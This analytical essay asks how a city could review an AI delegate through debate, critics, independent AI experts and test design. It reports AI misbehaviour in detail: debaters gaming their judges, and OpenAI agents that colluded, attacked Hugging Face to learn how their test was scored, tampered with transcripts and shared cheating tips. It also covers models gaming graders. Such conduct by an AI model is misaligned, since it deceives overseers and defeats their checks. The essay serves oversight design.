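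Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation of when a critic helps an AI judge. They had a strong model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge it. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less once the critic had responded and tended only to summarise the disagreement.

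Five pairings cannot establish a general rule, but the city could test for both conditions before the review. It could give the panel and the rival past awards with known errors and see whether the rival finds more of them than the panel does. It could then see whether panel members open the relevant file when the rival points to an error, or only note that the two AIs disagree.

Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. Judges improved mainly by accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting hardly any more right ones. A city with little money could therefore pay for one good written critique instead of a long hearing, as long as the critic is honest.

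### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

A debater rewarded for winning may learn to win without being right. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the solver worked alone, it learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete. The judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were correct.

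Adding a critic rewarded for defeating the solver prevented most of this. The judge stayed reliable much longer, and the solver's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with an answer key, which a city would not have, reached 77.3%.

But the critic also exploited the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply then helped, so a rebuttal may be necessary when one side is dishonest, even if it adds little when both are honest.

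Rhetorical tricks sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In some debates, one side used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Still, the 8.6-point shift was about as large as the whole gain from debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

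A debater can also mislead a judge without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows mathematically that a debater can win honestly while choosing among true arguments to influence what else the judge learns. Each slant can be too small for the opponent to prove, but the total effect grows with every round. A delegate could answer every question about late repairs correctly but still always pick examples that make the city's human engineers look careless. The researchers propose having the opponent look for a persistent slant across several rounds as well as single false statements.

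Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier study of moral and political questions, that an AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second. Debaters tended to choose the side that suited the judge's described outlook over the one they had favoured beforehand, but they were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured. A rival told to oppose a renewal it would otherwise support may therefore make a weak case, and the panel could mistake that weakness for evidence in the delegate's favour.

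### When the AIs settle the matter themselves

The city could ask the two AIs to find out why they disagree instead of having them compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on 620 expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, with one answer correct. In each round, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weaker model then judged the result.

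| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent reports | 57.0% |
| A joint attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

The joint attempt gave the best average, and even two separate reports beat debate. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate, perhaps because they could learn more from the conflict.

However, the two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on, so it added little judgment of its own. When the models agreed on something false, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, nothing stopped the error. The method also depends on both models trying to find the truth. In a renewal review, a delegate that persuaded its rival would in effect have won the case before the panel heard it.

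The panel could still use the method to narrow the dispute if it then checks the agreed facts itself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a strict way to check facts even with only one AI. The person picks what to check and gives the AI's explanations no weight until a check succeeds. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.

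Random sampling provides such a chance. Suppose the delegate claims that all 200 of its payments match the bank's records, and the panel checks 30 chosen at random. The panel has an 81% chance of finding at least one error if ten payments are wrong, but only a 15% chance if one is wrong. It can calculate these figures without knowing whether the delegate is honest. But the method works only for claims that can be broken into checkable parts, and a delegate's reason for rejecting a bid often can't be.

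### From an experiment to a renewal review

In their experiments, Rahman et al. and Carro et al. told each AI which side to argue. The lone consultant was wrong in about half the sessions. A delegate always has a reason to argue for renewal, and nobody knows in advance how often it will be right.

How consultancy compares with debate depends on how often the lone AI is right. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges finished with the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. If judges always responded this way, consultancy would give more correct verdicts than debate once the lone AI was right more than about 70% of the time. A city that had chosen its delegate well might then see no benefit from paying for a rival. But the remaining errors would mostly be the kind a review is meant to catch, where the delegate was wrong and the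 panel believed it.

The assigned debaters also had nothing to lose. In theory, a debater wants only to win, so it gains when its opponent loses. A delegate also wants to keep its mandate, and its rival may have other interests too. If the delegate will review the rival's work next year, both may do better by going easy on each other. Irving and colleagues warn that when both AIs can gain, they may agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

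Training might reduce the effect of such motives. Kenton and colleagues instructed some solvers to give wrong answers, and rewarding them according to the judge's verdict made them accurate again. They consider this a mild test, since the bad motive was only an instruction. The improvement also took many rounds of training, whereas a delegate's habits are already formed when its review begins. The benefits of a single hearing are closer to those in the experiments with untrained debaters.

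The questions differ too, because every experiment that measured accuracy used questions with known answers, such as who committed a crime in a story. Whether a city should renew a mandate depends partly on how much it values low prices over punctual repairs, which has no known answer. The panel can still separate out factual questions, such as whether the delegate passed on the complaint about the leaking roof. It could let the AIs debate those and weigh prices against punctuality itself.

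Finally, most of the debates were between equally able AIs, often two copies of one model with the same information. Irving and colleagues say that debaters must be roughly matched, because a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. A delegate with two years of files would have that advantage over a rival that first saw them a week before the hearing, even if both were copies of the same model. A copy might also not be independent of the delegate. To make the sides more equal, the city would have to give the rival the complete files and enough time to study them, and let it show the panel any page that the delegate disputes.

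## Can AI experts be independent of the AI under review?

A rival expert with the complete files and plenty of time may still favour one side without knowing it. Courts have long had this problem with human experts, because each side usually chooses and pays its own.

Researchers had noticed that when opposing experts scored the same sex offender's risk, each score tended to suit the side that had hired the expert. This could be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way, or because being hired changes an expert's judgment. Murrie and colleagues tested the second explanation in their 2013 paper, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files, but misled some into thinking they worked for the defence and others for the prosecution. Each expert met a real attorney and received the same four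 files, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

Experts who thought the prosecution was paying tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence was. Not every expert showed this bias, but those who did probably could not have reported it, since Murrie told PBS that everybody saw allegiance as a problem but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". Older clinicians suspected younger ones, and state employees suspected those in private practice.

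Lawyers' selection of favorable experts and experts' loyalty to whoever hires them both have equivalents when the expert is an AI. A developer could try five models and send the panel only the most favorable report. A line in the model's instructions saying who commissioned the report might also change its findings. The panel can test for this second effect far more cheaply than Murrie and colleagues could. It could give 100 copies of the expert the same 50 awards, telling half that the developer had hired them and half that the losing bidders had. If the first group reported six faulty awards on average and the second eleven, the panel would know that the expert's findings depended on who it was told had hired it.

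### Neutral experts and joint testimony

Courts can reduce the bias by appointing an expert themselves, as Murrie suggested to PBS, because neither side then hires the expert. But there may be nobody left to contradict that expert, and a judge who needed help with the subject would find it hard to notice a mistake. In a renewal review, appointment by the panel also would not remove any bias that comes from training if the expert is a model made by the delegate's own developer.

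Courts in Australia and England sometimes have the opposing experts testify together instead. The experts usually meet beforehand and write a joint statement of where they agree, where they disagree and why. At the hearing, the judge leads the discussion and the experts can question each other. This makes it harder for an expert to exaggerate, since the other expert understands the subject and can object at once. It also shows the judge which disagreements matter.

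But joint testimony cannot expose a mistake that both experts make. Suppose the delegate and the expert that checks its work each overlook one late contractor in five. If their oversights are unrelated, both miss 4% of the late contractors. If the expert is a copy of the delegate and overlooks the same ones, both miss 20%. Two different models that learned from much of the same text might fall in between. If their oversights had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 12%.

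### When investigators need an AI's help

The clearest example of AI experts reviewing other AIs comes from an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

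OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes both the incident and the weaknesses of the inquiry. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, one person would need more than thirty years of full-time work to read them all.

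The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the other agents came from an internal research model, which the investigators could not question because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

Sol searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance. Another copy of Sol then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones, followed up in the transcripts and wrote a report. The investigators checked what they could, but the copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and nobody had time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches.

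Some of the errors went unnoticed for a while. One copy left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed that agents had tampered with the transcripts. A later search found alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, but missed those made by the agent that had set up the main message board. The investigators saw only small, obvious alterations but could not rule out subtler ones. They thought a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

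Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and had described the change as a harmless diagnostic. The copy of Sol that wrote up the episode never clearly stated that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the episode, its assessment was even less accurate. It replied that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

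Wijk and colleagues found no specific sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They noted that Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew to be unwanted, and that reading about such cooperation might make it more inclined to collude. One of the investigators wrote on X, in a post archived by The Code, that they had no strong reason to expect deliberate sabotage from the AIs helping them. That is a reasonable judgment about probabilities, but it does not help a panel that wants evidence, because Sol could have produced the same report whether or not it was being honest.

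This uncertainty affects some findings much more than others. To test whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had Sol look for the agent that wrote each one. Sol found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more, and anyone with the files can check those matches. The investigators also reported that agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. That finding rests largely on Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning, and there were no known correct answers to compare it with. It is also the finding that a reader sympathetic to the agents could distort most harmfully.

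A panel could test the expert by planting known faults in copies of the files. If the expert finds 40 of the 50 planted faults and 120 real ones, the files contain roughly 150 real faults. The planted faults must look like the delegate's own work, since an expert that protects the delegate might still report everyone else's mistakes accurately. They should include wrong dates and sums, and also faults that require an unflattering judgment about the delegate's motives.

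Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI help would have been completely infeasible in the time available. They could perhaps have used another developer's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system read material it considered confidential. A model that anyone can download and run on their own computers would avoid this problem, if a good enough one exists.

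### Who set the terms

OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. It set the dates, from June 26 to July 13, and agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

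The excluded questions turned out to matter. In September, less than two weeks after the investigators published their report, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that other OpenAI agents had spent about two months using a little-visited wiki to swap tips on cheating. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. The investigators' report said that OpenAI's researchers had seen its models improvise message boards since at least May, but the investigators had no mandate to follow that up.

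Within the agreed dates, the investigators depended on OpenAI to supply the files. They first received about 80 transcripts, and then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI. On their second visit they traced a sample of messages and concluded that these transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It then invited them back and gave them a set of about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The enlarged collection covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The investigators discovered that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts only after they received these files.

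OpenAI gave the investigators more access than the single two-day visit it had originally offered. But they could have left with less than a third of the evidence and a different answer to the question about tampering. Control of the record is itself a source of power, and the company under scrutiny had it.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

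### The critics and METR's reply

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, said of the investigators, "Their access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion." He thinks groups like METR have to consider how closely they can scrutinize the company without losing that access.

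METR had not presented six days as sufficient. It had published a proposal for investigations of this kind in July, and The Decoder reports that METR expected a full one to take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues conceded much of Krueger's point in a footnote. They wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in. These considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stood by their substantive claims and thought OpenAI had set a strong precedent by being so forthcoming.

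This is more candid than seeing bias only in one's colleagues, as the forensic experts did, and it makes the report easier to weigh. It also suggests that money was not the main pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. In the same month METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could have paid for the models itself, but it could not have replaced the transcripts.

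Other critics wanted to remove the company's discretion altogether. Common Dreams quotes two experts who called for a federal body that would work with groups such as METR and have the power to compel documents and testimony. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

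A limited investigation can also be useful to the company it examines. Congressman Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. In its response, OpenAI cited the METR and Redwood investigation, among other things, but did not include the logs, and Casar (2026) called the response insufficient. A delegate's developer could likewise offer the city a friendly expert's report instead of the files.

### Would an AI expert side with the delegate?

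The agents in the July attack helped each other a great deal. Many shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail. Sol searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct and found between three and six genuine cases. None of those agents did so. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. An AI expert that behaved this way in a renewal review would take its doubts about an award to the delegate instead of the panel.

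One agent, however, recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it gave way. Training may explain the cooperation, since an OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain situations. The agents were also all trying to pass the same kind of test, whereas an expert has a different job from the delegate. So the attack shows that agents can form a group without being asked, but not how often an expert would join the system it was reviewing.

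Cheating can also spread by example. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of them quickly joined in. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Example was probably not the only cause, since Sol classified 97 of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. An AI expert has no such test to pass, but if it reads two years of the delegate's work, it may see hundreds of shortcuts that nobody challenged. The city could have it review a few awards with known faults before and after it reads the files, to see whether it has become more lenient.

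Favouritism towards a model's own family, meaning other models from the same developer, needs a different test, because the delegate's work might really be better than its competitors'. The city could ask two experts to review the same two sets of awards. In this invented example, the figures are faults reported per 100 awards:

| Expert | Delegate's awards | Awards by another developer's system |
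|---|---|---|
| From the delegate's developer | 30 | 45 |
| From the other developer | 40 | 45 |

Both experts find fewer faults in the delegate's work, so it probably is somewhat better. But the expert from the delegate's model family counts 15 fewer, while the other expert counts only 5 fewer. The gap of 10 between their counts could come from leniency towards a model of the same family or harshness towards a competitor. If the city had planted a known number of faults in each set, it could tell which expert was further off. Removing the delegate's name from the files may not prevent favouritism, because a model might recognise its family's style of writing.

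The panel should also check whether the expert changes its findings to save the delegate. The panel could give several copies of the expert the same file, telling some that a bad report will end the delegate's mandate and others that the report is only for training new staff. If the first group reports fewer faults, the expert is shielding the delegate from the consequences. This test works only if the expert believes what it is told, so the panel should run it before the real review, when the expert has less reason to suspect which answer matters.

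Finally, the expert and the delegate should have no way to communicate except through the panel. Separate accounts on one computer system are not enough. The agents in July sent messages through a shared service for installing software, which nobody had intended for communication. The delegate's notes are a harder channel to close, because the expert has to read them and the delegate could have written them with such a reader in mind.

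### What independence would require

The city could choose an AI expert from a different developer, but that developer might win the contract if the delegate lost its mandate. The city would have to bar that developer from bidding for the next term, and with few capable companies, it might find none willing to accept that condition. A downloadable model run by a university or an audit office might be better even if it were less capable, since its developer would not control how it was used and the city could test it as often as it liked.

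A delegate and an expert from different developers may still have similar training, because companies use much of the same public text and some train their models on the output of other companies' models. The city should therefore measure how much their errors overlap by giving them the same past awards with known faults and counting the faults they both miss.

The expert's pay should come from a budget that neither the developer nor the officials who bought the delegate control. A partisan rival can earn a reward for each verifiable fault, but a neutral expert must be free to report that it found nothing wrong, so neither its fee nor its next job should depend on its findings. If the same officials choose an expert every two years, whoever runs the expert will learn which findings those officials prefer. The city could avoid this by drawing the expert by lot from an approved list.

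METR's experience suggests that even a well-funded expert needs a right to access. The city could write that right into the delegate's contract before the term begins, when the developer still wants the work. The expert would receive the whole record, the panel would choose the dates and the questions, and somebody other than the developer would decide which trade secrets to keep out of the published report.

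People also need to read some of the awards the expert calls sound, because otherwise they see only the problems it chooses to raise. If at least 5% of those awards are faulty, a random check of 60 has about a 95% chance of finding one. A single faulty award would not prove that the expert was protecting the delegate, but it would give the panel reason to look further before relying on the rest.

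## How can a witness without a vote control the decision?

A delegate barred from voting can still influence the panel's decision, because it may have kept the records, proposed the measures of success and written the first summary the panel read.

Undue influence is how much the delegate's testimony changes its chance of renewal when its actual performance stays fixed. The two years of road repairs are over by the time of the hearing. If one way of describing them gives the delegate a 50% chance of renewal and another gives it 70%, the 20-point difference comes entirely from the testimony.

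True information can also properly change the panel's mind. If the panel wrongly believes that the delegate ignored the leaking school roof, proof that the delegate told the city engineer may raise its chance of a favourable decision from 40% to 60%. The baseline should be the chance the delegate would have if the panel knew all the relevant facts. The effect of testimony is proper if it moves the delegate's chance towards that baseline and undue if it moves the chance away.

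Informative testimony also helps the panel tell good delegates from bad ones. If a good delegate and a bad one each start with a 50% chance of renewal, it might move the good one to 80% and the bad one to 20%. If both rise to 70%, the testimony has helped both delegates without helping the panel distinguish them. A city could check for this kind of influence by giving 200 volunteers the same file, half with the delegate's own account and half with an engineer's plain account of the same facts, and comparing how many in each group would renew the delegate's authority.

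The same measure works for other things the delegate controls, including the test that it has to pass.

### Choosing the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed how much a party can gain just by choosing how to investigate. In their example, a prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert, but must report the full result honestly. The example also applies to a delegate that designs its own evaluation.

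Suppose the panel thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the delegate is fit for another term, and renews if that chance is at least 0.5. Without a test, the panel refuses. With a test that always reveals the truth, it renews 30% of the time. The delegate can raise this to 60% by choosing a test that every fit delegate passes and that three in seven unfit delegates also pass.

Out of 100 such delegates, 30 are fit and 70 are unfit. All 30 fit delegates pass, and so do 30 of the unfit ones. A delegate that passes therefore has exactly a 0.5 chance of being fit, and the panel renews it. (If the panel refused in a tie, the delegate would only need a slightly stricter test.) The other 40 fail, and the panel knows they are all unfit.

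Half of the delegates the panel renews are unfit, even though the panel knows why the delegate chose this test, reasons perfectly, and sees unfalsified results. It makes the right decision in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if it had skipped the test and refused everyone. A fit delegate's chance of renewal is 100% under either test, but the choice of this one exerts undue influence by raising an unfit delegate's chance from zero to about 43%.

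A delegate could propose such a test openly. Suppose fit delegates handle every difficult contract correctly, while unfit ones get three in seven right. A test with one difficult contract gives the result above. A test with five would let through only about one of the 70 unfit delegates, if their mistakes are independent. To get the weaker test adopted, the delegate only has to convince the city that one contract is enough.

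The delegate gains because the decision is all or nothing. An honest test cannot change the panel's belief on average. Here the belief ends at 0.5 for 60% of delegates and at zero for 40%, which averages to the original 0.3. If the panel awarded work in proportion to its belief, the delegate would expect the same amount of work whatever the test. With a single threshold, the delegate does best by raising the panel's belief just to the threshold in as many cases as possible. It loses nothing when the belief falls to zero in the other cases, since the panel would have refused them anyway.

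Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the party choosing the test knows no more than the judge. That assumption fits a delegate that proposes its evaluation at the start of the term, before it has done any work. By the end of the term, the delegate may know that it did badly, so the panel could treat a request for an easy test as a bad sign, much as it can treat silence.

A delegate with a good reputation has a different incentive. If the panel started at 0.6, it would renew without a test, so the delegate would do best to argue that a test was unnecessary.

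### Keeping the record and defining success

Routine record-keeping involves similar choices, even though it isn't called a test. Suppose 60 of 400 repairs finish late, and the delegate records bad weather as the reason for 35 delays and the contractor for 25. If the panel asks how often contractors were at fault, the answer is about 6% of repairs, although 15% were late. Every date is correct, and people could reasonably disagree about how much rain excuses a week's delay. This makes the problem harder to detect than the transcripts altered by the OpenAI agents, which contained something false that investigators could find.

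Choosing the definition of success after the work is over can have a larger effect. The city might care about price, punctuality, defects, complaints and the share of work that goes to local firms. Suppose an unfit delegate has a 30% chance of looking good on each measure, a fit one has an 80% chance, and the five results are independent. If the city names one measure in advance, the fit delegate is 50 percentage points more likely to look good. If each delegate can pick its best measure afterwards, the unfit one has an 83% chance of looking good and the fit one is almost certain to, so the difference falls to 17 points.

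### Speaking first

Many employers ask staff to rate their own work, then show those ratings to managers before the managers give theirs. Researchers have used this practice to study what happens when an interested party speaks first.

Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, describes an experiment in which Klimoski and Inks (1990) asked people to rate a subordinate. Those who received a favourable self-appraisal from the subordinate gave the highest ratings, those who received an unfavourable one gave the lowest, and those who received none fell in between. People also gave higher ratings if they expected to discuss them with the subordinate face to face.

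Later experiments found the effect mainly in ratings of poor work. In *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), 261 undergraduates rated a clerical task, and self-appraisals changed their ratings of poor performers but not of good ones. Objective comparison figures influenced the ratings more than self-appraisals did. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals* (2007) reports that students were more lenient towards moderately poor work after seeing a self-rating, but the results for very good work were not significant. If panels behave the same way, self-praise will mostly help delegates that should lose authority because their work is poor.

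Someone else's praise can have a similar effect even when the judge has measured the work. Shore, Tashchian and Forrester (2015), in *Effects Of Peer Ratings On Supervisor Ratings Of Job Performance*, gave 120 students an answer key and had them mark 40 items of a fictitious subordinate's work. The students therefore knew whether he had made 5 mistakes or 12. They then saw ratings from one or three of his co-workers and gave their own, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were:

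| Subordinate's work | Co-workers rated him low | Co-workers rated him high |
|---|---|---|
| 12 mistakes | 3.47 | 5.00 |
| 5 mistakes | 4.64 | 6.80 |

Students rated a worker with 12 mistakes and admiring co-workers higher than one with 5 mistakes and critical co-workers. The co-workers' opinions moved the ratings by 1.8 points, while the quality of the work moved them by only 1.3. Three co-workers had no significantly greater effect than one. The students may have assumed that co-workers knew something the answer key left out, and sometimes that assumption is sensible. But when another copy of the delegate praises its work to a panel, that copy may know nothing beyond what is in the file.

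The effect of self-ratings looks smaller in a real firm. *Can Gender and Race Dynamics in Performance Appraisals Be Disrupted?*, by Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, examines a multinational financial company whose managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before rating them from 1 to 5. In 2016 the company could not share the self-ratings in time. Managers' average ratings fell, and the correlation between their ratings and employees' self-ratings dropped from 0.46 to 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Most of the agreement remained, perhaps because managers and employees were judging the same work.

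Nobody had randomised the change, so something else about 2016 may have contributed. In place of the self-ratings, the managers also seem to have relied more on the ratings they had given the year before. The correlation between their new and previous ratings was 0.43, compared with 0.38 in normal years, and earlier self-ratings may well have influenced the previous ones. A delegate's second review could have the same problem. Even a panel that never reads the delegate's self-assessment will know that the last panel renewed the mandate, and that panel may have read one.

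Self-ratings also favour the confident. Women at the company rated themselves lower than men did, and women of colour rated themselves lowest, according to Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the research. The researchers had no objective measure of performance to compare these ratings with. Two AI delegates with identical records could also rate themselves differently if one developer had trained its model to sound modest.

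The Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025) reports that the company has stopped sharing self-ratings with managers. Bohnet notes that employees can still rate themselves and discuss the result after the manager has decided. A renewal panel needs the delegate's facts before it decides, but it doesn't need the delegate's self-rating until the members have written down their own ratings of the delegate.

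Speaking first also matters less when judges know that they will have to explain their decision. Fredholm describes a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people read evidence from a murder trial in different orders. The order affected their view of the defendant's guilt unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify that view. Telling them afterwards did not help. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who knew the views of the person they would answer to tended to adopt them. A duty to explain its decision may therefore do little for a panel that already knows the mayor wants renewal.

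In Fredholm's own experiment, students watched a recorded lecture and rated the teaching assistant who gave it. All of them expected to meet the assistant. Those who also expected to explain their ratings to a faculty member judged the overall level of the performance more accurately. Students were more lenient when they thought the ratings would inform an administrative decision than when they thought the ratings would only help the assistant improve. A renewal review also leads to an administrative decision.

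### Arguing well

A delegate that speaks last can still be persuasive. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19, a lone AI seems to have argued for false answers as effectively as for true ones. Assuming judges were equally accurate before hearing either kind of argument, the AI raised support for its answer by 23 points when it was right (from 61% to 84%) and by 24 when it was wrong (from 39% to 63%).

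Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring undue influence directly, because they varied the rhetoric and found that rhetorical tricks helped whichever side used them. The 8.6-point shift they measured would change the result of about one review in twelve.

A real delegate could be more persuasive than these AIs, since it has answered officials' questions for two years and may have learned which arguments each of them accepts. But the panel has records to check and a duty to take its time.

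### Becoming costly to replace

A delegate can also influence the decision long before the hearing. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Managerial Entrenchment*, describe how company managers make investments tied to themselves, so that shareholders find it costly to replace them. These managers are then less likely to lose their jobs, can extract higher pay and more perks, and have more freedom to set the company's strategy.

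The city could become dependent in the same way without anyone planning it. Contractors may adapt their bids to the delegate's format, the delegate may store inspection reports in a form that other systems cannot read, and the officials who used to award the contracts may have left.

Suppose renewing an unfit delegate or refusing a fit one would cost the city $10 million, and replacing the delegate has its own cost. As the cost of replacement rises, the panel should be willing to renew at a lower chance that the delegate is fit. The table assumes, as before, that the panel starts by giving the delegate a 0.3 chance of being fit.

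| Cost of replacement | Lowest chance of fitness at which the panel renews | Renewals with a full test | Renewals with the delegate's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 30% | 60% |
| $2 million | 0.4 | 30% | 75% |
| $4 million | 0.3 | 30% | 100% |

The delegate is no more fit in the last row than in the first. At $4 million, the panel renews the delegate unless a test shows it is unfit, so the delegate only has to prevent a test to stay in place. A full test would still protect the city, because even at $4 million, replacing a delegate known to be unfit costs less than keeping it.

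The panel is right to count the cost of replacing the delegate, since residents would have to pay it. Some of that cost comes from losing the delegate's useful experience, as it would with any good official. The influence is undue when the delegate creates the cost through choices that don't improve the repairs, such as using a private file format when a common one would work as well. The developer can also exploit the cost by raising its price for the next term to just below what the city would lose by switching.

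### Two disclosures by Anthropic

AI companies already use their models to help assess AI models, and Anthropic disclosed two examples in 2026.

Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. It disclosed this in the system card, the report released with the model in February. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend, could influence the tools meant to measure it. It also warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

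Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thinks its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims of its own, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. The second reason is partly circular if Anthropic looked for such evidence partly with tools the model had helped to fix. However, outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model.

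A model could distort its score without dangerous aims. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 tests, and its developer asks it to look for broken tests among the 20 it failed. It correctly identifies eight, the developer removes them, and the score rises to 80 out of 92, or 87%. If the same share of the tests it passed were broken, removing those too would bring the score back to 80%. A human engineer could make the same mistake by investigating only the failures.

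Changes to the tools can affect a score. In one of Anthropic's later corrections to the card, a better method of detecting cheating lowered Opus 4.6's best single-agent result on BrowseComp, a test of web searching, from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic listed that correction, but its account of the debugging includes no such list, so readers cannot tell which scores the model's work affected, or by how much.

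The second example is in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May. In the section "Claude's review of this assessment", Anthropic printed the opinion of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, on a near-final draft of the chapter on Opus 4.8's alignment. Mythos Preview had access to many of the company's internal discussions, and Anthropic asked it to compare them with the draft and report any material misrepresentation or missing concern.

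Mythos Preview called the draft broadly accurate and found no false statements, but it recommended three improvements. The draft concluded that Opus 4.8's growing tendency to speculate about how graders would mark its work had not affected its outward behaviour. Mythos Preview recommended acknowledging more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for gaming the training process. It also recommended connecting separate pieces of evidence that Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and confirming that a claim about late training applied to the version being released. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of gaming.

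Anthropic also published the request it had given Mythos Preview, and disclosed that unless it told the model to avoid earlier reviews, the model found its review of Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one. The managers in Bohnet and colleagues' study seem to have relied on the previous year's ratings in a similar way.

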